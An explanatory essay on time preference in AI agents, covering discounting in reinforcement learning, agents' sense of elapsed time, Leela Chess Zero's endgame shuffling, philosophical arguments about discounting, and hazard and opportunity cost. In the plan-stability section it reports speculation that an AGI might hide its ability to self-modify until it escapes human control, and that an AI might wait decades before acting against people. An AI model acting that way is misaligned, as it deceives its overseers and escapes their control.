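# Whether time should matter to an AI agent, and how to find the source of its urgency

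## What it means for time to matter to an agent

An AI agent is a program that works on a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Some agents accept lower-quality work to finish sooner. This tendency is called urgency, and it is measured by how much quality the agent gives up.

Suppose a coding agent is told to repair a fault in a payments program and to run all forty tests before submitting. It writes a repair, runs two of the tests and submits with hours to spare. The repair breaks something that the other thirty-eight tests would have caught. The log records every command, but not why the agent submitted early. The developers want to know the reason because the remedy depends on it. If the agent misjudged how much time it had, for example, changing its training rewards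 may not help.

### Rewards, returns and the discount factor

Most of the vocabulary for discussing time in agents comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a system by trial and error using numerical scores. The agent acts in an environment, which is everything outside the agent, here the files, the computer, the tests and the user. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action, given what it has observed so far. After an action, the environment may return a number called a reward. An episode is one complete run, here from the opening instruction to the submission. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns economists against equating reward with utility. Developers specify a reward in advance, whereas an analyst has to infer a person's utility from their choices.

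The return adds up the rewards of an episode. If rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number from 0 to 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ. At γ = 1, a reward counts in full however late it comes, and at γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

For values of γ in between, the easiest figure to grasp is the half-life, the number of steps h after which a reward's weight falls to one half. Solving γʰ = ½ gives h = ln(½)/ln(γ). *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses the same expression for an agent's effective horizon, the span of steps that holds half the weight the agent gives to the future. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) tabulates the half-life for several values of γ. It discounts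 past events, but the arithmetic is identical.

| Discount factor γ | Steps until a reward's weight halves | Total weight of all steps, 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.58 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 13.52 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 68.97 | 100 |

Raising γ from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore lengthens the half-life about tenfold, from roughly 7 steps to roughly 69. At 0.999, it is about 693 steps.

An example with invented numbers shows how discounting could lead an agent to skip tests. Suppose that a correct repair earns a reward of 1 and a faulty one earns 0. The repair is 80% likely to be correct now, and twenty more steps of testing and correcting would raise that to 95%. At γ = 1, testing first is worth 0.95 and submitting now is worth 0.80, so the better policy runs the tests. At γ = 0.99, the twenty-step delay multiplies the later reward by about 0.82, which reduces the value of testing to 0.78, so the better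 policy submits at once. The two options are worth the same at a γ of about 0.991. Below that value, an agent that had learned to maximise the discounted return would submit early because its training rewarded it more for doing so.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives the general rule behind this calculation, which is that an agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and act when the two rates are equal. In the example, the expected reward grows by about 0.86% a step over the twenty steps, which is less than the discount of about 1% a step.

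A discount factor can express pure time preference, which means valuing an outcome less only because it comes later, or it can express risk. If each step has a 1% chance of crashing the run and losing the reward, the probability of still being able to collect the reward after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, which is the weight that γ = 0.99 assigns to it. The chance of loss per unit of time is called the hazard rate. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that learning with a discount function amounts to making the policy robust to the matching hazard.

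Developers often had neither meaning in mind. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that reinforcement learning researchers mostly treat the discount factor as a setting chosen for computational convenience, even though it makes agents impatient by design. A value of 0.99 in a training script is poor evidence that anyone wanted the agent to hurry.

### Clock time, steps and tokens

The exponent in γᵗ counts steps, and a step has no fixed length in seconds. In the usual scheme, which *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls turn-based, the environment pauses while the agent selects an action, so the agent could deliberate for a second or a week and get the same return. A command that runs a six-hour test suite may also count as one step, while ten one-second commands count as ten. An agent that tries to use fewer steps would then favour the six-hour command over the ten short ones.

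Roboticists have to deal with this directly, because a robot's surroundings do not pause. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) defines the discount per second and converts it to steps. A factor of 0.5 per second, which sounds very impatient, becomes about 0.98 per step for a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds. If engineers doubled the rate of readings but kept the factor at 0.98 per step, the robot's rewards would lose value twice as fast in clock time.

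Thinking time can also matter without any change to the formula for the return. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained agents on games that continue while the agent plans, so the ghosts in Pac-Man keep moving and the pieces in Tetris keep falling. A longer search finds better moves on average, but a plan that takes k frames to compute arrives k − 1 frames later than an immediate reaction. The delay hurts the agent only through what happens in the game during those frames. The best amount of planning varied by position, and a small learned controller that chose the amount each time outperformed every fixed amount.

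Language models add another possible unit of time, the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The models produce text one token at a time. According to *SeeUPO* (2026), developers who train them by reinforcement learning count either a single token or a whole sequence, such as one complete turn in a conversation, as a step. The choice changes what a given discount factor means. At γ = 0.99, the half-life is 69 steps, which is a substantial working session if each step is a turn but only a few sentences if each step is a token. If the coding agent writes 200 tokens a turn, its twenty turns of testing come to 4,000 tokens, and 0.99 to the power of 4,000 is effectively zero. To keep the 69-turn half-life at that rate, a developer would need a discount factor of about 0.99995 per token.

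In practice, many developers avoid the problem by setting γ to 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that this is common for language models because every response has a finite length. A lower value would favour brevity, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the discount factor as the term that determines the preference for concise responses. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes training in which only the last token of the entire run earns a reward. With γ = 1, the return then equals that reward, whether the agent wrote 500 tokens or 500,000. If an agent trained this way hurries, the discount factor is not the reason, though a separate penalty on steps or length might be.

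A policy can respond only to its inputs, whatever its objective. If two situations differ only in the time, and no input reveals the time, the policy treats them alike. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) illustrates this with an agent that has to reach a goal before a cut-off. The agent always headed for the nearest goal when its input left out the remaining time, even if it could not get there, but with that information it learned to stay where it was if it could not reach a goal in time.

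A language model is in a similar position. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token time, the number of tokens, from wall-clock time. A model generates text at a fairly steady speed, so it can use the length of its own output as a rough clock. Between messages it computes nothing. A user may spend fifteen minutes writing ten words or paste in ten pages within seconds, so the model can't tell from the text alone how much time has passed. In one experiment, six models judged which of two answers had taken longer to generate, and they were right 67% to 92% of the time from the text alone. The researchers then added timestamps showing that the longer answer had taken less time. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, fell to 27%, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B followed the timestamps and scored 99%.

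An agent that is given the time will not necessarily use it well. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether agents look up information again once it has had time to go stale, and compared their decisions with those of human judges. The agents did about as well as random guessing without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with them, where guessing would score 50%. Further training on this skill showed promise.

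Newer models estimate time well when they have clues to it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to estimate the length of a run they had just finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 when its transcript contained timestamps and similar cues, and by a factor of 5.38 without them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were off by factors of about 2.6 without cues. For Sol and Astra, most of the error without cues came from runs on short science questions. An agent that can run commands can also look up the time, so its awareness of time often depends on what it checks and what its developers show it.

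### The training objective, the assigned task and the learned goals

The training objective is everything that training optimises: the rewards, the discount factor, any penalties, and the form of the loss (the formula that converts results into changes to the model). The assigned task is what a user or operator asks a trained agent to do, including any deadline. The two can put different time pressure on the agent. For example, developers may have penalised long runs in training, and a user may later tell the same agent to take as long as it needs.

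A deadline in the instructions is only text that the policy reads. In their experiments, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added one sentence asking the agent to work for a stated period. Nothing prevented the agent from stopping early, and it was forced to stop only at twice the longest period requested for that task. How closely an agent follows such a sentence depends on how it was trained to respond to similar ones.

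What the trained system pursues is a separate question. Rawat distinguishes a training phase, in which the system's parameters change, from an execution phase, in which they stay fixed. Some systems keep learning during execution, such as a hotel pricing program that learned from real bookings. But a policy with fixed parameters needs no reward to act, and the training objective influences it only through the parameters that training produced.

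Those parameters produced behaviour that scored well in the training episodes, but more than one goal could have produced the same scores. If the long runs in training mostly failed, because hard problems take more steps, a policy might learn to finish early even with γ = 1 and no penalty on length. It might then keep this habit in tasks where working longer would give better results. Calling the habit a goal or a preference describes which outcomes the system's behaviour regularly favours, whether or not the system feels impatient.

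### Four possible causes of haste

An agent can finish early without being hasty. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared each agent's score on a task at the longest and shortest periods they had requested, which typically differed by a factor of sixteen. The score was the same for nearly two thirds of tasks. An agent loses nothing by stopping when more work would not improve the result. The payments agent did lose something by skipping the tests, because they would have caught the fault. If it skipped them to finish sooner, one or more of four causes led it to do so.

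- A cost of time in the training objective: a discount factor below 1, or a penalty on steps or length, made early submission score better in training.
- Instrumental urgency: the agent's goal never mentions time, but delay would lower the chance or the amount of success, for example because the server is about to shut down.
- A mistaken belief about the time left: the agent would have run the tests if it had known that it had hours to spare.
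- An emergent time preference: training left the agent with a preference for sooner outcomes that the training objective does not call for.

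## Arguments that a learning system should be indifferent to elapsed time

Four arguments support the view that a learning system has no reason of its own to care how long something takes. Many objectives depend only on the result. Valuing an outcome less merely because it comes later is hard to justify ethically. Most ways of discounting delay make an agent's plans unstable. And a machine does not age, get hungry or become bored. Each argument has some force, but an agent that is completely indifferent to time may put off its reward forever.

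### Objectives that score only the result

A win at chess counts the same after 5 moves or 50. If a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the discount factor γ is 1, then two strategies that win, draw and lose equally often have the same expected return, however long their games last. Many other tasks can also be scored by result alone, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid or whether the repair to the payments program works. An agent trained on such an objective gains nothing by giving up quality for speed.

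Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained by volunteers, is a practical example of indifference to elapsed time. Like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which inspired it, Leela learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates the likely result of a position and suggests promising moves, and a search uses both to choose a move.

Leela became very strong but was often slow to finish. *TCEC S17 SUper FInal report* (glbchess64, 2020) describes a 100-game match in which Leela beat Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, by 52.5 points to 47.5. According to the report, Leela ground its opponent down instead of looking for the quickest mate. Leela sometimes let a winning position slip into a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks by the losing side. According to a forum post titled *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, Leela gave away pieces for nothing in won endgames and played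 properly only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

The scoring probably explains this. In a completely won position, many moves lead to the same estimated result, so the search has little basis for choosing between them. As the fiftieth move approaches, further delay would turn the win into a draw, so moves that make progress score higher. The forum post is only one user's observation, but the developers also recognised the aimless play and called it "shuffling".

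As a remedy, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced support for a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) lists it among the features that the original AlphaZero lacked. The prediction alone doesn't make an engine prefer short games, so the developers also planned for the search to use it to choose the shorter route to a win. They hoped that using it in training games would teach the network to avoid shuffling by itself.

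Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes how the search uses the prediction. Leela evaluates positions on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When the evaluation is above 0.80 or below −0.80, the search adds a bonus to moves that shorten a win or lengthen a loss. It multiplies the predicted difference in length by a slope and caps the result at 0.03. With the slope of 0.0027 in Leela Chess Zero's published tournament settings, a move that shortens the game by ten moves gains 0.027, before a further adjustment for how clearly Leela is winning. The cap applies from about eleven moves.

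The cap limits how much Leela will give up for speed. A bonus of 0.03 is worth as much as a three-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning instead of drawing. The bonus also makes Leela prolong games it is losing, as would a discount factor below 1, which shrinks a later loss as well as a later win.

The case supports the argument from results, but it also shows that indifference differs from patience. An engine whose objective ignores the length of the game has no more reason to prolong a game than to shorten it. Small differences in its estimates and the details of its search determine the timing, and the developers had to add a preference to get the behaviour they wanted.

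Time can also matter indirectly under an objective that ignores game length. Every extra move gives Leela another chance to blunder away a win. A player who runs short of time on the clock also has to move after less search. According to glbchess64, Leela missed a win in game 18 of the match and blundered in game 27 while short of time.

### The ethical case against pure time preference

Several moral philosophers have argued that the date of a benefit or harm has no importance in itself. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that when a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, although the future may deserve less weight where it is more uncertain. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, in a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on a weak imagination. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons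 and Persons* (1984), compared distance in time with distance in space. Nobody thinks an injury matters less because the victim is farther from the person who caused it. Parfit argued that if a later harm is less likely to happen, people should give it less weight because of the lower probability, not because of the date.

Suppose that the weight given to a person's welfare falls by 5%, compounded, for each year of delay. Saving one person from torture today would then outweigh saving 168 people from torture a century from now. If the same rate had applied since 1600, one person alive then would have counted for more than a billion people today. Opponents of pure time preference compare this to other kinds of discrimination, because the people who count for less differ from the others only in when they were born.

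The interest people ask for when they lend money is weak evidence of pure time preference, even if it accurately predicts how they invest. Someone who can earn 5% interest elsewhere would want $105 next year in return for $100 today even if they cared equally about both years. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, show that anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate i will discount money by a factor of 1/(1 + i) a year.

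Another reply is that preferences need no justification. An agent can competently pursue almost any goal, including one that gives less weight to later events, so a discount rate need not be a mistake in reasoning. This is a fair answer to the claim that every rational agent must be neutral about time, but not to the ethical argument about what agents ought to value. A trained system will not become neutral just because neutrality is right, but the ethical argument gives its designers a reason to avoid discounting people's welfare when they choose its objective.

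It is less relevant to an agent that hurries through an afternoon's work. Even a weight that fell by 5% a year would fall by only about six parts in a million over an hour. If the twenty extra steps of testing in the payments example took an hour, someone with a strong pure time preference by the standards of this debate would still want the agent to run the tests. The factor of 0.99 per step that made early submission worthwhile discounts the future far more steeply than any rate the philosophers were disputing.

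### An argument for preferring the earlier

A few philosophers defend a bias towards earlier events. In *The Sooner the Better*, Saad (2023) argues that a rational agent should prefer good events to happen earlier and bad events to happen later, other things equal. The argument depends on theories about whether past and future events exist, not on risk or human psychology.

According to the growing block theory, past and present events exist but future events do not, so reality is like a block that grows as new events occur. Saad gives the example of a bowl of blueberries that he could eat now or later in the day, with the same pleasure and nutritional benefit. If time is finite and this theory is true, eating the blueberries earlier means that the event will have existed for longer by the end of time.

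Saad connects existence with value through a principle called Amplification: if two events are otherwise alike, the one that will have existed for longer is better if it is good and worse if it is bad. This requires a "live" version of the theory, in which past events keep their value. In a "dead" version, the pleasure of the meal stops counting once it is past, so it makes no difference when the meal happens.

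Saad's argument does not require certainty about any of this. If an agent thinks there is a small chance that the live growing block theory and Amplification are both true, the earlier meal has a slightly higher expected value, unless some other possibility favours the later meal by as much. Two of the other main theories of time, presentism (only the present exists) and the static block theory (all times exist equally), favour neither meal.

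The shrinking block theory favours the later meal. It holds that future events already exist and drop out of existence as time passes, so a later event exists for longer. Saad considers this theory less plausible than the growing block theory, which fits the common intuition that the future is open while the past is settled, and explains what makes statements about the past true. Amplification also has at least some intuitive support, whereas the opposite principle, that longer existence reduces value, has none.

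Infinite time complicates the calculation because both meals might exist forever. Saad appeals to dominance, arguing that the agent should eat earlier if doing so may be better and is not worse in expectation.

The argument is weakest where it connects existence to value. People generally think an hour of pleasure is better than a minute, but the longer pleasure is felt for an hour. A one-minute pleasure that stays in the block for a billion years is still felt for only a minute. Saad acknowledges this gap, but replies that past events exist in the same way as present ones on the live theory, so the intuition should lend some support to valuing how long a pleasure exists as well as how long it is felt. A reader who gives no weight to that reply will see no reason to prefer the earlier meal, and one who finds the growing and shrinking theories equally odd will see a much weaker reason than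 Saad does.

Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion is modest. Saad writes that it does not come close to justifying a discount rate, and he restricts it to events that are equally valuable apart from their timing. An agent could use it to choose which of two equally good repairs to submit, but not to justify skipping the tests, since the untested repair is worse. Even Leela's small bonus has a larger effect, because it can outweigh a slight difference in the expected result.

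### Discounting that keeps plans stable

An agent's plans are stable if it will still want to carry them out when the time comes, unless it learns something new. In the mid-1950s, the economist Robert Strotz showed that if the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only kind that always keeps plans stable. The formula for the return uses this kind of discounting.

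The proof is short. Let D(n) be the weight of a reward n days away, with D(0) = 1. Suppose that an agent can have a reward X on one day or a reward Y on the next. When the first day is n days away, the agent prefers X if

D(n) · X > D(n + 1) · Y, or equivalently X/Y > D(n + 1)/D(n)

As the days pass, n falls while X and Y stay the same. The preference is certain to remain unchanged for every pair of rewards only if the ratio D(n + 1)/D(n) is constant. If that ratio is γ, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on.

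Miller and Yampolskiy give an example of what happens otherwise. On Tuesday, an agent will have to choose between receiving 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. It uses a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t days away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). The table compares this agent with one that does not discount and one that halves a reward's weight for each day of delay.

| Weight of a reward t days away | Value on Monday of 16 and 30 | Value on Tuesday of 16 and 30 | Behaviour |
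|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 and 30 | 16 and 30 | Plans to wait, and waits |
| 0.5ᵗ | 8 and 7.5 | 16 and 15 | Plans to take 16, and takes it |
| 1/(1 + t) | 8 and 10 | 16 and 15 | Plans to wait, then takes 16 |

Economists call the change in the last row a preference reversal. The agent learns nothing new between Monday and Tuesday, and the rewards stay the same. A coding agent with such preferences might plan a full round of tests at the start of a run, then skip them and submit when the reward for submitting is close.

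However, an agent can be stable without being indifferent to time. The agent that discounts by half each day is very impatient, yet it never changes its mind. The argument rules out hyperbolic weights and many others, but it allows any γ above 0 and up to 1, so it cannot show that γ should be 1.

The condition that weights depend only on delay also matters. If an agent attaches its weights to calendar dates, those weights can follow any pattern without causing a reversal. Suppose the hyperbolic agent fixed its weights on Monday, giving ½ to Tuesday and ⅓ to Wednesday from then on. On Tuesday, it would still value the two rewards at 8 and 10, so it would wait.

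Miller and Yampolskiy apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. They argue that an AGI with unstable preferences would want to fix its weights in this way, because its future self would otherwise spoil its present plans. They give six reasons why it might not do so, at least at first:

- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its own goals.
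- It may have goals that count against making the change.
- It may be able to bind its future self by other means, such as limiting that self's intelligence, resources or information.
- It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until it has escaped human control.
- It may lose too much by pausing to make the change, even for a few nanoseconds, if it is racing to capture resources in an expanding universe.
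- It may have no single measure of elapsed time to tie its weights to, because clocks run at different rates near a black hole or at very high speeds.

Miller and Yampolskiy conclude that unstable preferences would make an AGI much harder to predict, and they urge programmers to choose stable ones if they can. This is sensible advice, since designers would also have to understand the conflict between an agent and the future self it tries to restrict. Their prediction that an AGI whose goals emerge unpredictably will almost certainly have unstable preferences is less convincing. They base it on the fact that most possible discount functions are unstable, but we can't infer from this which functions training tends to produce. Their suggestion that an AGI might pick up unstable preferences from people has a more specific basis, since many human preferences are unstable.

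An unstable agent also need not be irrational or in conflict with itself. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that economists' definition of rationality permits unstable preferences. People often cope with them by making commitments, such as promising to pay a roommate $1,000 if they fail to clean their room. An agent that foresees its preferences reversing can also plan around the change and drop plans it would later abandon.

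### The absence of ageing, hunger and boredom

Much human impatience has obvious causes. People prefer a meal now because they are hungry, and they may not live to collect a reward due in fifty years. Boredom makes a long wait unpleasant even when waiting does no other harm. A program can sit idle for a week without discomfort, and its operators can copy its files to new hardware when the old hardware wears out. Roman Yampolskiy has suggested that an AI might wait for decades before acting against people.

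The argument rules out some familiar explanations for haste and is a useful warning against assuming that an agent that hurries must feel something like human impatience, but it doesn't show that the agent will be patient. Leela had no body before or after its developers added the bonus for shorter wins, yet the bonus gave it an incentive to finish sooner. A discount factor or a penalty on steps could do the same for another agent.

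An agent that does not age may still have little time, because operators shut systems down, replace them with newer versions and cut off runs that take too long. A language model also learns from text written by people who were hungry, bored or in a hurry, so it could reproduce their choices without having the needs that led to them.

### Endless deferral

The main technical objection to indifference is that a patient agent may never collect its reward. Suppose that an agent with a discount factor of 1 can take a prize only once, and that the prize is worth n/(n + 1) if the agent waits n steps before taking it. The prize is worth ½ after one step, ⅔ after two and 0.99 after ninety-nine.

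Waiting one more step always increases the prize, by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so an agent that compares taking the prize now with taking it one step later will always wait and never receive anything. An agent that looks further ahead can recognise that waiting forever is worth 0, but for any plan that collects the prize at some step, collecting it one step later is better. The possible returns get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, so no best policy exists.

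The same difficulty would affect an agent that could either produce something or improve its means of production. If each improvement added more output than the agent gave up to make it, the agent could keep building better factories and never produce anything. The payments agent faces a milder version, since further testing might always reveal another fault.

The agent could accept any result close enough to the upper limit. With a tolerance of 1%, it would stop after ninety-nine steps. The designers would then have to decide how much quality to give up for an earlier finish. More common fixes change how the objective treats time.

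#### Discounting

With a discount factor below 1, the agent compares the growth of the prize with the cost of another step. It should wait as long as

γ · (n + 1)/(n + 2) > n/(n + 1)

which simplifies to n + 1 < 1/√(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the agent takes the prize after three steps, when it is worth 0.75. At γ = 0.99, it can stop after nine steps with 0.90. At γ = 0.9999, it can stop after ninety-nine with 0.99. A designer can therefore get as close to the full prize as desired by raising γ, provided that γ stays below 1.

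This works because the prize's growth slows. If the prize grew by 2% a step, an agent with γ = 0.99 would gain about 1% in discounted value for each step it waited, so it would wait forever. Discounting prevents endless deferral only if it eventually outweighs the growth, which depends on the environment as well as on γ.

Discounting also removes almost all weight from the far future, as Goetz argues in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagines a civilisation spreading from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light and getting value from every star it reaches. On his simplest assumptions, the value available each year grows with the square of the time elapsed. He then halves the weight of that value for every ten years of delay, a rate suggested by returns on investment.

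The discount soon overwhelms the growth. The post says that everything after the first ten years accounts for 3.3% of the total, but by its own formula 3.3% is the share of the first ten years. The correct figures still support the post's conclusion. The years after the first century contribute about 3% of the total, and the years after the second about 0.01%. The expansion would take 50,000 years to reach the edge of the galaxy, so nearly all of the galaxy would count for almost nothing.

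The same thing happens at any constant discount rate, as long as value grows no faster than some fixed power of time. A γ closer to 1 only delays when the future becomes negligible. Goetz considers ways around this, such as a loophole in physics that would allow exponential growth. But if value grew faster than the discount, the total would be infinite, and the agent could again defer forever.

Some readers took the calculation as a reason to reject exponential discounting, since people do seem to care about their grandchildren and about research that may pay off only after they die. Others replied that any other form of discounting would make people's plans unstable. One commenter agreed and concluded that the alternatives to exponential discounting were preferences that change over time or no discounting at all. Goetz points out that without discounting, the vast quantity of future value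 could outweigh any concern for people alive now.

#### Finite horizons

A deadline also solves the problem. If the agent can collect no later than step 1,000, the best policy is to wait until then and take a prize worth 1000/1001. The finite length of a language model's responses is a limit of this kind, and it lets developers train with γ = 1.

The deadline has to be fixed. Suppose the agent always plans 1,000 steps ahead. At each step, its best plan is to collect the prize at the end of that period, but the end moves one step later every time the agent acts. It never collects the prize, for the same reason that an agent without a deadline never does.

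A fixed deadline creates a different problem, because the agent ignores everything after it. An AI that planned for exactly a thousand years might accept a catastrophe in year 1,001. Defenders of finite horizons reply that people living in year 1,000 would not want a catastrophe the following year, so an AI that served their wishes until the end would have to prevent it. This reply works only if the AI's objective includes those people's hopes for the future. An AI that maximised the number of working machines until year 1,000 would have no reason to maintain them for year 1,001.

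#### Average reward

The remaining repair is to maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited future. This avoids discounting, because a reward in the distant future counts as much as one today. But if an agent has only a single prize to collect, its average is zero whether it collects the prize early, late or never, because a prize of at most 1 divided by an ever larger number of steps approaches zero. For the same reason, an agent could waste its first million steps without lowering its long-run average.

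Average reward does better when the task repeats. Suppose taking the prize uses one step, and a new prize then starts to grow from zero. An agent that waits n steps each time earns n/(n + 1) every n + 1 steps. Waiting nine steps earns 0.09 per step, waiting two earns 0.22, and waiting one earns 0.25, the highest possible average. The agent that would have waited forever for a single prize now takes each one when it is worth only half its limit, because waiting longer would delay every later prize.

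## How urgency follows from an objective that never mentions time

An agent with no preference about time itself can still have good instrumental reasons to hurry. The server it works on may crash, a rival may take the prize first, or the agent may have better uses for its time. Whether it should hurry in a given case depends on how much it would lose by waiting and how much quality it would give up by hurrying.

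### The waiting rule

Tannira and Bettencourt derive their rule for when to wait from a short formula. Suppose that an agent can collect a reward once, at a time t of its choosing. Let R(t) be the size of the reward at that time, and D(t) the weight that the agent gives to a reward collected then. The value of collecting at t is

V(t) = R(t) · D(t)

The reward usually grows while the agent waits, and the weight falls. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the proportional rate at which the value changes:

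V′/V = R′/R − (−D′/D)

The first term is the growth rate of the reward, and the term in brackets is the discount rate. The value rises while the growth rate is larger and peaks when the two are equal, which gives the rule. If both rates are constant, there is no such peak, and the agent should either collect immediately or wait forever.

If a reward is worth t at step t, its growth rate is 1/t per step, which is 20% at step 5, 10% at step 10 and 5% at step 20. With a constant discount rate of 0.05 per step, the agent should collect at step 20, when the two rates are equal. An agent that can first collect at step 5 values the later reward of 20 at 9.4, compared with 5 for collecting at once, so it waits. At step 15, it values the later reward at 15.6, compared with 15 for collecting at once, so it still waits. An agent that arrives at step 25 should collect the 25 units immediately, because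 waiting until step 30 for 30 units would be worth only 23.4.

Losses reverse the effect of patience, so a more patient agent acts sooner. An agent that does not discount should deal with a growing loss at once, because every delay makes it larger. An agent that discounts at 5% a step would keep postponing a loss that grows at 3%. Tannira and Bettencourt compare this to runaway debt.

The rule works the same way whatever makes the weight D(t) fall. Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to three origins: impatience, the risk of being unable to collect the reward later, and a change in the standard that gives the reward its value, such as inflation. Only impatience is a preference about time, so an agent without it still has to allow for the other two.

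### Hazard

A constant hazard has the same effect as a discount factor, as in the earlier example of a run that might crash. If the hazard rate is λ, the probability that an agent can still collect after t steps is

s(t) = e^(−λt) = γᵗ, where γ = e^(−λ)

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* proves that an undiscounted agent facing this hazard and one that faces no hazard but has a discount factor of γ assign the same value to every policy, so they rank policies identically. The agent in the linear example would collect at step 20 whether its rate of 0.05 came from impatience or from hazard. Hazard can also prevent endless deferral, as discounting can.

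An agent seldom knows the exact hazard. Peter Sozou, a biologist, showed in 1998 what happens if it has only a spread of possible values in mind. Suppose that the hazard stays constant during a run but that the agent does not know its value, and that the agent's beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Small hazards are then the most likely, and large ones are possible. Averaging the survival probability over these beliefs gives

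s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting. The table compares it with a known hazard of the same average size.

| Steps of delay | Chance of surviving a known hazard of 0.05 | Chance of surviving an uncertain hazard with mean 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 17% |

The two columns diverge because the average includes some very safe environments, which account for most of the long runs. Uncertainty about the danger makes the agent more willing to accept long delays.

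*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* tests this in a simple environment called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths and collects a reward at the end if it survives. The first path takes 1 step for a reward of 1, the second takes 4 steps for a reward of 2, the third takes 9 steps for a reward of 3, and so on. At the start of each run, the environment draws a hidden hazard from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. If the hazard were always exactly 0.05, the 9-step path would be best. With the uncertain hazard, the 16-step and 25-step paths tie for best. An agent trained to discount hyperbolically estimated the paths' values with an average squared error of 0.002, while agents with a single discount factor had errors of 0.566 or more. One of those agents, with a factor of 0.975, still picked a best path, so an agent can choose well even with the wrong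 kind of discounting.

Uncertain hazard also explains some apparent preference reversals. Someone who prefers $1 million from a stranger today to $1.1 million tomorrow may still prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. Both choices are sensible if the stranger might break the promise. A stranger who has kept a promise for a year is probably reliable, so the extra day adds little risk.

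For the same reason, an agent that learns from its own survival can keep its plans stable even though its discounting is hyperbolic. After surviving T steps, it should lower its estimate of the average hazard from k to k/(1 + kT). The new estimate gives future rewards the same relative weights as when the agent made the plan, so the agent has no reason to change the plan. Reversals occur if the agent forgets this evidence and starts again from k at every step.

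A hazard justifies haste only if it is large enough. In the payments example, where testing raises the chance of a correct repair from 80% to 95%, skipping the tests would make sense only if the risk of a crash that destroys the work were above about 16%. Many real hazards are much too small to explain the haste that people attribute to them. Tannira and Bettencourt report that the risk of death predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than researchers measure in humans and animals.

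The equivalence between hazard and discounting also assumes that the agent cannot change the hazard. If it can save a copy of its work elsewhere, it can remove most of the danger and then take its time. A discount factor in its objective would still penalise delay after the backup.

### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of time is what an agent could have gained by spending the same time on something else. It can make hasty work the better choice even when nothing threatens the agent.

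Suppose someone spends every day playing the board game Go in a coffee shop, starting a new game as soon as the last one ends. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, and the player can choose between two speeds.

| | Slow play | Fast play |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a game | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Chance of winning | 70% | 60% |
| Expected points per game | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Expected points per hour | 0.4 | 0.6 |

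A player in a coffee shop who can keep playing games all day should play fast and accept more losses. If the shop is about to close and there is time for only one game, playing slowly is better. The player has the same goal in both cases and never values a point less because it comes later.

Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, give a general formula for this cost. If an activity pays r and takes time t, and the agent earns ρ per unit of time overall, the activity is worth

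r − ρt

The second term is the number of points the player would usually earn in the time the game takes. A player who earns 0.6 points an hour by playing fast values a slow game at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A fast game is worth 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, because the player earns points at exactly the usual rate during it.

The time between games matters as well. If the player needs 20 minutes to find each new opponent, a slow game takes 80 minutes in all and a fast one takes 40. The player then earns 0.3 points an hour at either speed. If the search takes longer, the player earns more per hour by playing slowly, because rushing a game saves a smaller share of the total time.

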